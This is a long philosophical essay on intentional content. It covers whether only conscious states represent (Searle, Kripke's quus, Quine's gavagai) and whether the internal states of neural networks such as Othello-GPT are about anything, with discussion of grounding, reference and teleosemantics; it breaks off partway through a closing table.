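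Campbell's account of how people normally single things out is therefore easier to defend than his claim that only conscious attention could do this. Smithies's argument about justification supports the stronger claim better than Campbell's does, provided one accepts its view of what justifies beliefs. Neither claim requires the relational view of experience, because someone who thinks that experiences represent can also say that conscious attention selects their objects.

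Conscious attention does not make phenomenal character any more particular, either. The woman on the lawn can attend equally closely to each of the two yellow balls, and her experiences are still exactly alike. Her thought today is about one ball because she is attending to that ball, which is a fact about her relation to it and not only about how things look to her.

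## Whether states without consciousness have content of their own

When D.F. posts a card through a slot whose tilt she cannot see, some state of her brain must vary with the tilt, or her hand would not turn correctly. Vision scientists would say that this state represents the tilt. Some philosophers think it does so only in a borrowed or loose sense because, in their view, genuine content requires consciousness. They argue that only consciousness could make content as precise as that of people's thoughts, or make a thing present to anyone.

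### The evening star and the morning star

Hesperus is the evening star and Phosphorus is the morning star, but both are the planet Venus. Someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is. The two beliefs would be about the same planet but present it differently. John Searle called the way a state presents its object its aspectual shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of his argument:

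1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have aspectual shapes.
3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), Searle called the required link to consciousness the Connection Principle. He used it to argue against theories in which people follow rules, such as rules of grammar, that they could never become conscious of following.

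Searle thought that no facts about neurons or behaviour could make a belief present Venus as Hesperus rather than as Phosphorus. But a state's role in the mind seems able to account for part of this difference. A sailor might have one inner state that she updates at dusk and uses to steer west, and another that she updates before dawn and uses to steer east. Both states track Venus, yet they lead her to different conclusions and actions. Robert Van Gulick objected in 1995 that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already has consciousness built into it. If an aspect is how a thing seems from someone's point of view, then unsurprisingly only consciousness provides one, but then it is unclear why every intentional state needs one. On a more neutral notion, the difference between the sailor's two states might be enough to give them different aspectual shapes.

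Martin Davies replied, also in 1995, that Searle might be right about one kind of intentionality while cognitive scientists use others. Davies's example, which Kriegel mentions, is a stage in David Marr's theory of vision at which the visual system represents the distance and slant of visible surfaces. People cannot become conscious of this stage in any ordinary sense. Yet it represents a surface's slant relative to the viewer rather than the ground, which seems to be one way among others of presenting the slant. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) similarly relies on Millikan's theory of functions, which defines intentionality without mentioning consciousness.

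Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, asked what it means to claim that an unconscious state could be conscious. They looked for a version of the claim that was plausible and also conflicted with cognitive science, as Searle thought it did. It is plausible that a creature that was never conscious could have no beliefs, but psychologists can accept this, since the people they study are conscious. Psychologists can also accept that someone could consciously think what other people represent unconsciously. A linguist does this whenever she thinks about a rule that she believes English speakers follow. It also doesn't matter if people could conceivably become conscious of such rules. A pill that let people introspect their grammatical processing would not refute linguists' theories.

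To create a conflict, Searle has to claim that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious, given the laws of nature. Fodor and Lepore doubt this for reasons that do not depend on any theory of content. Whether a state is a belief, a doubt or a wish depends partly on its effects, and becoming conscious changes those effects. For example, someone with a word on the tip of her tongue can often guess its first letter and number of syllables. On one standard explanation, her representation of the word is active, but not active enough to be conscious. When it becomes active enough, its effects change so much that she may be in a new state rather than the old one made conscious. The two states could still have the same content, just as a whisper and a shout can even if that whisper could not have been a shout. The old state would then have had content although it could not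 have been conscious.

Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical, and Smithies has proposed a version of the principle that avoids it. As Pitt explains, Smithies requires only that an unconscious belief tend to cause a conscious judgement with the same content, not that the belief itself become conscious.

Another difficulty with appealing to dispositions is that a disposition to produce something is not the thing itself. Schröder (1995) objected that potential consciousness does not preserve aspectual shape the way actual consciousness does. Pitt similarly argues that if a state has an aspect while it is unconscious, then aspects do not require consciousness, and if it has none, then by Searle's first step it is not yet intentional. Searle could answer that having an aspect unconsciously just *is* having the right disposition, but then he needs to explain why the sailor's dispositions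 to steer and to draw conclusions would not also count.

### Rabbits and sums

Many defenders of phenomenal intentionality rely instead on how precise people's thoughts are. In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since every rabbit has parts still attached to it. The speaker's causal links to rabbits are also links to those parts. Selection does not distinguish the two meanings either, because a creature that benefits from responding to rabbits benefits equally from responding to their undetached parts. Quine argued that counting would not settle the matter, even though one rabbit has many parts, because the linguist could also translate the speaker's words for "one" and "same" differently. Yet a person thinking about a rabbit seems to know that she is thinking about the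 animal and not its parts. Defenders conclude that even a Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth could not tell which she was thinking about.

Saul Kripke gave an example from arithmetic in 1982. He invented an operation called quus:

- x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Suppose Anna has never added a number as large as 57. Her past answers, such as 50 for 20 plus 30, fit both plus and quus. Now someone asks her for 68 plus 57. The correct answer is 125 if she means plus, but 5 if she has meant quus all along.

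Anna would surely say 125, but Kripke argued that what she would say does not settle what she means. She may be disposed to forget to carry a digit, but that would not make the resulting answers correct. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. A rule could differ from addition only for those numbers and still fit every answer she would ever give.

Kriegel describes how philosophers use such cases to argue that only conscious states have content by themselves. They claim that content a state has by itself must be determinate, and that only phenomenal character makes content determinate without outside help. But the first claim is not obvious. Dennett and Bergman think a frog's visual state can represent something even if no fact settles whether its content is a fly or food. A tracking theorist can also adapt David Lewis's answer to Putnam and say that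 rabbits and addition are more natural candidates for content than undetached rabbit parts and quus.

### What it is like to think of a rabbit

Phenomenal character can explain the difference between the two rabbit thoughts only if they differ in phenomenal character. Both might come with the same mental image of a furry animal, so the difference has to belong to the thinking itself. The argument therefore requires that thoughts have their own phenomenal character, as Pitt holds, and that it vary with what a person is thinking. A general feeling of understanding would not be enough, because it could be the same for thoughts about rabbits and thoughts about their parts.

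Galen Strawson supported this kind of phenomenology by comparing an English speaker and a French speaker who listen to the news in French. Both hear the same sounds, but only the French speaker has the experience of understanding them. Kriegel added a case with two languages whose words look and sound alike, where the same passage is a report of a distant war in one language and a bedtime story in the other. Two people who each know only one of the languages would both understand the passage but experience it differently. Critics such as Michael Tye reply that images and emotions could account for the difference, since someone who hears about a war may picture ruined houses and feel afraid.

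Siewert looked for thoughts without images. In his example, a man at his front door reaches into his pocket for his key, finds nothing and suddenly thinks he may have locked himself out. Siewert says the man need not picture the key or say any words to himself. Critics report less phenomenology in their own sudden realizations, and it is hard to see how introspection alone could settle who is right.

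Mendelovici tried to construct a case in which two people have different thoughts but the same images and words. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, but both look like circles. Imagine a woman who mistakenly uses the word "megagon" for chiliagons. She looks at a chiliagon and thinks "that is a megagon", while you look at a megagon and think the same words. If your experience differs from hers, the difference probably comes from what each of you is thinking. But the experiences belong to different people, so nobody can compare them by introspection, and the case does not show that they differ.

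Alvin Goldman appealed to words on the tip of the tongue. A person who cannot find the sound of a word is still conscious of what she wants to say. Eric Lormand replied that she experiences only effort and a kind of gap, much as one can hear silence. Pitt has argued instead from the fact that people usually know what they are thinking without working it out, which he thinks only the phenomenal character of thought could explain. Joseph Levine suggested that a person might form, without inference, a second state that represents what she is thinking. Pitt answered that this would not work without the phenomenology Levine wanted to avoid.

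These cases make it plausible that conscious thinking involves more than images and inner speech, but they do not show that its phenomenal character varies as finely as the rabbit example requires. Loar, Bourget and Mendelovici defend phenomenal intentionality, but they too think that the phenomenology of thought is too limited to determine everything people seem to think.

Arithmetic is an even harder test. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning plus is an experience with a special quality, and replied that such an experience would no more help Anna with 68 plus 57 than a headache would. Philosophers who identify phenomenal character with content can say that the experience of meaning plus, unlike a headache, is already about addition. But they still have to explain how an experience lasting a few seconds could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. Without such an explanation,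 it is unclear that phenomenal character distinguishes plus from quus. In 2012, Philip Goff asked whether someone who knew all the physical facts would know that a person experiences plus rather than quus, and used this question to argue that physicalists will find it very difficult to explain a phenomenology of thought.

Pautz has objected that arguments from determinacy lead to dualism. If the phenomenal character of Anna's experience determines what she means, and the physical facts do not, then the physical facts cannot determine that phenomenal character either. Anyone confident that the mind is physical will therefore reject one of the premises.

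A defender can weaken the argument and claim only that behaviour and tracking don't determine content, while the brain states that produce consciousness do. But then a Martian who knew enough about those brain states *could* tell what Anna means. The defender would also have to explain how a brain state could determine that someone means plus rather than quus, which seems no easier than explaining how anything else physical could.

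### Present to someone

Another argument does not depend on how precise content is. Tracking relates a person to things such as balls and colours, which seem well suited to be the contents of her experience. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders find it mysterious how merely tracking these things could let her entertain them, reason with them or find them by introspection. Consciousness seems different, because it is hard to conceive of someone having a reddish experience without representing red. But Papineau conceives of this when he imagines a brain that forms by chance in space. It is also less mysterious how states could support reasoning if they have suitable effects on one another. The argument is most convincing about what it is for something to be before a person's mind.

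Kriegel describes this as the difference between representing something and representing it *to* someone. Tree rings can represent a tree's age to a botanist, but only because she has a separate thought about the rings. An unconscious state of someone's visual system might represent a circle to a neuroscientist in the same way. A conscious experience of a circle represents the circle to the person who has it, without needing another state. Kriegel doubts that Millikan's theory captures this sense of "to someone". On her account, a state represents something for the system that uses it, and that system might be the mechanism that moves a toad's tongue.

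A cognitive scientist can agree that tracking does not explain presence, because she needs content only to explain success and failure. Shea's machine stopped short of its charging point when a fault made one of its registers misrepresent the machine's position. The same kind of explanation works for D.F. Suppose a state of her visual system usually corresponds to the tilt of the slot, but one day is off by 20 degrees. Her hand turns too far and the card hits the disc. The scientist can explain this by saying the state misrepresented the tilt, whether or not the tilt was present to D.F.

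This is a good reply to the claim that unconscious states have no content *of any kind*. It does not explain what it is for a ball to be before someone's mind, but the scientist need not claim that it does. To object further, a defender of the claim has to show that a state represents something only if it makes that thing present to the mind. Pointing out that tracking does not produce such presence shows only that tracking and presence are different.

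### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

Five minutes ago, you probably believed that monkeys like bananas, although you were not thinking about monkeys. Anyone who holds that content requires consciousness has to account for this belief, and for unconscious processing such as D.F.'s.

Searle's account treats the belief that monkeys like bananas as a disposition to think so consciously, but conscious thoughts are sometimes a poor guide to belief. Christopher Peacocke pointed out that a man may sincerely think that he is not sexist and yet behave in plainly sexist ways. We would normally say that he has sexist beliefs, although his conscious thoughts have the opposite content. The account also does not cover the state that guides D.F.'s hand if that state could never become conscious, and Searle accepts that such states have no intentionality.

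Kriegel's account covers both cases. He imagines an ideal interpreter who is perfectly rational and knows every fact except which unconscious states have which contents. An unconscious state has a certain content if it is disposed to make such an interpreter ascribe that content to it. The interpreter need not exist, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Since the interpreter would ascribe the content in conscious thought, unconscious content still depends on consciousness. On this account, the man has sexist beliefs if they best explain what he does.

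Pitt replies that different possible interpreters, in different conditions, might ascribe different and even inconsistent contents to the same state. He also thinks that no interpretation can give a state content it lacks, and says that "as-if content is not content". A creature is not in pain just because someone could interpret it as being in pain. Kriegel could answer that a banknote really is worth ten pounds, though its value depends on how people treat it. The two disagree about whether unconscious content is more like pain or more like the value of a banknote. But even if Kriegel is right, his ideal interpreter needs some reason to ascribe one content and not another. If those reasons come from what a state tracks and does, a tracking theorist may wonder why the interpreter is necessary.

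Pautz gives consciousness a larger role. On his account, a person's sensory experiences and their causal roles determine what it is rational for her to believe, and this helps determine what she does believe. Suppose a woman seems to see a yellow ball on the lawn, goes into a certain inner state and walks over to kick the ball. Her experience makes it reasonable for her to believe that a ball is there, and treating the inner state as that belief makes the best sense of her as a rational person. Causal links to her surroundings then determine which ball the belief is about.

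Pautz's account has the advantage of not requiring a special phenomenology of thought. He might even use it to answer Kripke, if it would be unreasonable for someone with Anna's experiences to follow a rule like quus. But the account depends on the claim that consciousness is needed to make beliefs rational. Smithies made a similar claim about the super-blindsighter. Anyone who thinks that reliable unconscious processes can justify beliefs will reject the claim, but could keep Pautz's appeal to rationality and leave out consciousness.

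Mendelovici denies that any of these unconscious states is intentional. Woodward explains in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* that Mendelovici still allows for beliefs people are not thinking about. On her view, a person believes that the Acropolis is in Athens if they are disposed to accept that they represent this. They then have the content in a derived sense, much as a pen can stand for a person because someone decided it does. People do not attribute contents to their early visual processing in this way, so it lacks even derived content. Mendelovici allows that such states represent in a weaker sense, because they track things and play useful roles.

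Pitt thinks that anyone who makes content a kind of experience must, to be consistent, either deny that there is unconscious thought or accept that some states have phenomenal character without their subject being conscious of them. He does not rule out either option. If there is no unconscious thought, unconscious states can still lead to one another in the patterns that logic requires, much as a calculator's states can, without having any content. If there is phenomenal character that the subject is not conscious of, unconscious states could have content of their own, but it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether a state had phenomenal character that its subject could not notice.

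### Whether the disagreement is about a word

Much of this dispute is about what should count as representation. Mendelovici and Shea could agree that the state guiding D.F.'s hand correlates with the slot, that this correlation explains her success, and that she is not aware of the tilt. No experiment on D.F. would then decide between them. Pitt grants that unconscious states may have "intentionality" in some sense, though not the sense in which thoughts have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement over beliefs nobody is thinking about may also be partly terminological, since most participants agree that such beliefs are dispositions of some kind.

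If someone who holds that only conscious states have content of their own accepts all the facts about tracking and function, she loses little by letting vision scientists say that unconscious states "represent" things. The scientists also lose little by admitting that they have not explained what it is for a ball to be present to someone's mind. But using different terms for tracking and presence does not settle how the two are related. Dretske and Tye hold that presence consists in tracking that plays a suitable role, so that there is only one basic phenomenon, while Mendelovici holds that no amount of tracking adds up to presence.

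The question also matters more for beliefs than for early vision. Suppose a man keeps forgetting his brother's birthday because of a resentment he cannot admit to himself. If the resentment has content, it is directed at his brother, and we can ask whether he has good reason for it. If it has none, whatever makes him forget only works *as if* he resented his brother. Pitt thinks that causes without content could explain the same behaviour, so watching the man would not settle the question. But whether he is being unfair to his brother does not seem to depend on how we use the word "representation".

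## Whether the internal states of artificial systems are about anything

Researchers who study artificial neural networks talk about representations as freely as vision scientists do. They may say that a pattern of numbers inside a network represents a disc on a game board, whether or not they think the network is conscious. The pattern may really be about the disc, or it may only correlate with the disc in a way that makes it convenient for people to treat it as a representation.

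### From the Chinese room to vectors

In 1980, Searle argued that running a program is not enough for a computer to understand the symbols it processes. He imagined sitting in a locked room with a rule book in English while people outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he does not know. He identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which happen to be good answers. Nobody in the room understands Chinese, though the people outside may think someone does. Searle concluded that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it. Some critics replied that the man in the room is one part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

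In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything by themselves, whether or not the computer understands them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad proposed connecting some of the computer's symbols with sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that this only connects one representation with another and does not explain how the sensory representation comes to be about anything.

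A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and training adjusts the vectors so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for Harnad's puzzle as it applies to these models. They illustrate it with an example that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers them both. The castaways may read its signals as about coconuts, although the octopus has only ever dealt with signals.

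Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that "grounding" has at least five meanings. A representation might be grounded by referring to something in the world, or by being linked to sensations and movements, to other words, to what two speakers both take for granted, or to a store of facts. Only the first connects representations to something beyond other representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind but thinks nobody has yet solved the problem.

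### A network that learned Othello

Ordinary text covers so many subjects that it is hard to test what a language model's states correspond to. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello instead. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show its current colour.

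The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next token in such lists. The lists used 60 tokens, one for each tile except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The network was given no rules and no board, and nothing in its input indicated that the tokens stood for places. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from championship games between people. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network had not just memorized games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

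They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program that learns to work out some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. These probes had to work out whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong about more than 20% of the tiles. More complex, nonlinear probes were wrong about as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong about roughly 26%, so most of their success depended on what the network had learned.

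*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this result to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your current game of Othello. If an animal had made the grid and could also call out legal moves, you would suspect that it was keeping track of the board. But the seeds might have no effect on its calls, which you could test by swapping one seed for the other kind and listening for a change.

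Li and colleagues similarly altered the activations until the probe's output for one tile changed, for example from white to black. They repeated this at each later layer, because otherwise the network partly restored the original position. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, whereas its original predictions would have contained 2.68. In positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These unreachable positions provide better evidence, because no list of games could have shown the network which moves follow them.

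Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network represents the board linearly, not nonlinearly as Li and colleagues had thought. Linear probes work well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. They cannot recover a disc's colour, because that requires combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. The researchers could also control the network's predictions by adding vectors to its activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a network with only one layer.

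In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99% accuracy in what the researchers call unsupervised grounding, and learned similar features of the board.

Models that learn from ordinary text also have states whose structure matches something outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study that recovered the locations of cities and countries from several models with better-than-chance accuracy. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes computers use for certain colours, and it then produced good codes for colour words that were not among the examples. Another study compared 12 language models with 14 models trained only on images and found that a simple linear mapping could connect their internal spaces.

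Matching structure does not determine what a state is about, however, as Othello illustrates. Rotating the board 180 degrees and renaming every tile to match leaves the opening position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The random games in the training data would therefore have been just as legal if each token had stood for the opposite tile. Nothing inside the network could determine whether one of its states concerns the top left corner of the board or the bottom right. If the state concerns one corner and not the other, something outside the network must make this so.

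### Words that inherit their reference

A causal theorist would look in the history of the training data for the fact that makes a system's states about something. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this idea to argue that a model's words might refer to things even though the model has only received text. They compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, who is taking a logic class and sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has made a mistake about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants have not made a mistake about anyone.

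Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. He can still refer to Peano, despite knowing little about him and being unable to tell him from Gödel, because he picked up the name from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, Putnam pointed out that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because they rely on others who can tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that language models receive more than meaningless shapes, since the text they receive has the same history as the sentence Luke read.

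On this account, whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers. Membership may require an intention to refer, which a model might lack, but Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this intention cannot be very demanding. If Luke had to intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, he would be referring to Gödel instead of Peano. A speaker may need only an implicit intention to use the name as others do. A small child can have this intention and ants cannot, but language models are a hard case. Some philosophers will think that intending anything requires consciousness, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave the matter open.

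They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen of text, which he answers with his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably agree that he has referred to Peano, so the example is good evidence that isolation from things does not prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who presumably wants to get out, so someone who doubts that language models can want or intend anything could accept that Izzy refers and still deny that the models do.

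Other philosophers set different requirements for reference. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin thinks chatbots can refer but plain language models cannot. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think models are not members of the linguistic community, but their words still refer because the models are sensitive to whether their data are intelligible. Millière and Buckner warn in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that a causal link inherited from human speakers might not be enough for reference unless the model also has functions that involve the world.

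Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), agree that what an expression is about depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. But they think expressions can acquire meaning in many ways, perhaps including some nobody has discovered. As Mandelkern and Linzen explain, Cappelen and Dever do not think the usual accounts, in their current form, apply to language models, because philosophers based those accounts too closely on human beings.

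Inheritance can explain the Othello network's outputs better than its inner states. Players in the championship games placed discs on a tile and recorded the moves, so the network's token for that tile has a history that leads back to it. This history could also settle which corner a token refers to. But no community used the activations that encode the board before the network did, so they have no earlier reference to inherit.

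On a simpler causal theory, the activations could carry information about the discs, since the discs helped produce the list of moves the network received. This is harder to claim for the version that learned from random games, because a program chose those moves and nobody placed a disc. That network's states still correlate with the position on the board, but the position is only what follows from the moves and the rules, and it is hard to see how something so abstract could cause anything. On a purely causal theory, the states may therefore have to be about the list of moves, which did affect the network.

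### What training gives a state the function of doing

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) adds a requirement from teleosemantics. On this view, an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of doing so.

They think language models easily meet the first condition. People write about the world they live in, so patterns in their writing carry information about it. The chain from the world to the model is long, but so are many of the chains that connect people with things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because they have heard or read about it.

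The second condition is harder to meet. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next token. Suppose some state helps the model predict "wet" after "It has been raining, so the lawn is". The state's function might be to carry information about rain. Or it might only be to carry information about which words tend to follow "raining", because the actual weather never affected whether the prediction was right.

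Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In one common method, people rank a model's answers by how helpful, harmless and truthful they are. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and developers train the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. If truthful answers score better, the states that survive this training do so partly because they helped the model produce true answers. A false answer is then a failure to do what the training selected those states for, just as a toad fails when it snaps at cardboard.

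*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that this account of what the training selects is wrong. It concludes that before the further training a model's states represent how often words occur together, and that afterwards they represent what people *believe*. Cojocariu likewise objects that the models' connection with the world derives from the people who rate their answers.

Suppose most of the raters share Luke's belief about Peano. They will rank answers that name Peano above answers that name Gödel, and training will strengthen whatever state leads the model to name Peano. That state misrepresents who proved the theorem if its function is to help produce true answers, but it works as it should if its function is to help match the raters' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a state that matches people's beliefs usually carries information about the world too, because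 the world shapes most of what people believe. But this shows only that the state meets their first condition. The dispute is over which information the state was selected *for* carrying, and here the objection seems strong, because only the rankings affect the training. Developers can also train models on problems that a program can check, such as by running code the model has written. The reward then doesn't depend on any rater's beliefs, so these cases support Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument better than rankings do.

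On their account, giving a model cameras or a robot body would not be enough. They imagine a network that learns to continue recordings of everything millions of people see, hear and do. Despite its very rich sensory data, the network would still only be predicting the next piece of a recording. They make a similar point about SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break instructions into steps. The robot moves real objects, but its successes and failures never change the language model. By contrast, in a 2020 experiment, an agent in a virtual room learned that an object was called a "dax" and received a reward for picking up the right thing. Its states were useful because they corresponded to objects in the room. In a blog post about the final paper, they add that some recent robots, such as those that use Google's Gemini Robotics, learn in a way that connects seeing, acting and succeeding.

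They argue more tentatively that predicting text alone can be enough in a domain with strict rules, such as Othello. Which tokens can come next depends on the position, so a state that tracks the position helps the network predict them, which is why training preserved it. One could object that the state tracks only the list of earlier moves. Many lists lead to the same position, so perhaps the state represents that one of them has occurred. But the interventions count against this, because they also worked for positions that no legal list of moves could produce, where there is no such list for the state to represent as having occurred.

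On Shea's theory, the content of a state is the information that most directly explains how the system succeeds. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, so a state probably represents a disc as that player's rather than as black. If researchers change the state, it misrepresents the disc, which explains why the network then predicts an illegal move. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models might be just as successful without referring to the world. At least for the Othello network, the board position seems to partly explain its success.

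How much this shows about other models is less clear. Coelho Mollo and Millière count a game as a small world outside language. Even if they are right, the rules of Othello connect every move exactly to the position, while no rule that strict connects the word "apple" to apples. Unless something besides the training task connects the network's states to one corner of the board, they also have no more to do with that corner than with the opposite one.

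If every function a network has comes from its developers, its content is only derived. In a comment on the blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that meaning enters these systems from outside, through the people who write the training text, choose the goals and interpret the results. Shea agrees that deliberately designed functions cannot explain original content. But the developers of Othello-GPT did not design its board states and had to search for them. They chose what to reward, like a parent who smiles when a child claps. On Shea's theory, the child's clapping has a function that does not depend on what the parent had in mind. This reply is convincing for anyone who already thinks that learning can create functions.

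One can accept all this and still deny that a model has a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of its states have content, not that it understands anything or is conscious. Grindrod similarly applies Millikan's theory to a model's words, on the grounds that the model produces them by using a mapping between its states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if Grindrod is right, this leaves open whether the model uses the mapping *intentionally*, and so does not justify attributing mental properties to the model.

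### Working out what a state represents

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers describes a way to investigate what content the internal states of artificial systems have, if any. Much existing research looks for features inside a network, such as a direction in its activations that corresponds to a colour. Chalmers also wants to identify the system's attitudes, such as what it believes or wants to be the case. The ideal result would be a running record of these attitudes, which he calls thought logging.

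A thought log requires what Chalmers calls a psychosemantic theory, which specifies what it takes for a system to have an attitude and what determines the attitude's content. Given a complete theory, complete knowledge of the system's algorithm and any relevant facts about its environment, one should be able to work out its attitudes. Nobody has a complete theory, but Chalmers thinks partial theories for certain systems or attitudes are likely to be possible. He also expects studying AI systems may help philosophers improve their theories of content.

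The facts about the environment are essential if any theory that appeals to causes or history is right. Someone who knew every number in the Othello network could tell that one of its states concerns a corner, but not which corner. The log would also have to do more than list the discs. The network's board states resemble beliefs in that new moves update them and they guide its predictions. But nothing in the experiments suggests that the network wants to win, and the training of the version that learned from random games did not favor playing well.

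Researchers also have to choose what to look for. Li and colleagues trained their probes to find black and white discs because people think of the board in those terms. Their linear probes did badly, although the network contained a simple linear code for "mine" and "yours". Researchers can try the few plausible alternatives in Othello, but it is much harder to know what the alternatives are for a model that has learned from a large part of the internet. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such a model may have partly or wholly alien content because it learned so differently from people. For example, a state that seems to represent honesty might represent something that usually goes with honesty but that no human language has a word for.

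Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask which part of an AI system has the content. Many AI systems now combine one or more language models with a memory, a search tool and programs that act on a computer. If such a system keeps a note that a file is missing, the content might belong to the language model, to the note or to the whole system over the course of a task. They think different parts may get their content in different ways.

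### If content requires consciousness

Many defenders of phenomenal intentionality would accept the results of the Othello experiments but deny that the network's states have any content of their own, because a small network that predicts moves is presumably not conscious. On Kriegel's version of the view, if extended to machines, the board states would have derived content because an ideal interpreter would ascribe it to them. On Mendelovici's, they represent a board only for the researchers who take them to do so, as a pen can stand for a person. Pitt would say that they work only *as if* they had content. Cojocariu takes a related position, treating grounding as something that living organisms achieve through experience.

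Further experiments on the network would not settle the disagreement between defenders of phenomenal intentionality and tracking theorists, and neither would further experiments on D.F. But if someone built a conscious system, defenders of phenomenal intentionality would say that at least some of its states had original content, however it was trained.

Researchers cannot easily tell from what they measure whether a system is conscious. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added the activation pattern for a known concept to a language model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Models could sometimes detect and name the concept. The paper suggests that this might be evidence of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, but says the results do not directly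 bear on whether there is anything it is like to be the model.

The same is true of evidence about a global workspace, a system that makes selected information available to many specialized processes at once. Some scientists think the human brain has one and that information becomes conscious by entering it. If researchers find something similar in a language model, they will have learned how the model is organized. To conclude that it has experiences, they would also need to assume that this kind of organization is enough for experience, which philosophers dispute.

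Dretske and Tye come close to making this assumption, because they count a tracking state as an experience if it is available to the systems that form beliefs and guide action. The Othello network seems to have no belief-forming system, so its states would represent discs without being experiences. A more complex system might have tracking states that are available in this way. Its experiences would then represent whatever those states had the function of tracking, which for a language model might be words rather than the things the words are about.

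On Papineau's qualitative view, an unconscious network could represent an Othello board if it had suitable links to one, and a conscious network could have experiences that represented nothing. Suppose that a network trained on Othello is conscious, and that a certain pattern of activity in it is an experience. If a faulty computer filled its memory by chance with the same numbers as the trained network, and running them produced the same pattern, this second network would have the same experience. But that experience would have no content, because no training or causal link would connect it with a board.

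Training could also give two identical experiences different contents. Two conscious networks might learn from the same strings of numbers, which record games played on real boards in two laboratories. One laboratory numbers the tiles from the top left corner, and the other numbers them from the bottom right. The networks could end up in the same states, yet one network's experience would represent a disc in the top left corner and the other's a disc in the bottom right. A defender of phenomenal intentionality would have to say that the two experiences have the same phenomenal content, and that any difference in which corner they represent comes from something else.

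This possibility matters for interpreting what a system writes. If a conscious language model wrote "I see a yellow ball", the words might refer to yellow balls because of their history in human speech. That would not show that the model was having an experience as of a yellow ball, or that its experience was about anything.

The table applies each account to the Othello network's board states. It leaves out naive realism, a theory of perception, because the network does not perceive a board.

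| Account | Verdict on the board states | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or informational links | They represent discs in recorded games, but perhaps only lists of moves in random ones | Such links are enough for content |
| Reference inherited from speakers | The output tokens may refer to tiles, but this does not extend to the board states | The network belongs to a community of speakers, or something else lets it inherit their reference |
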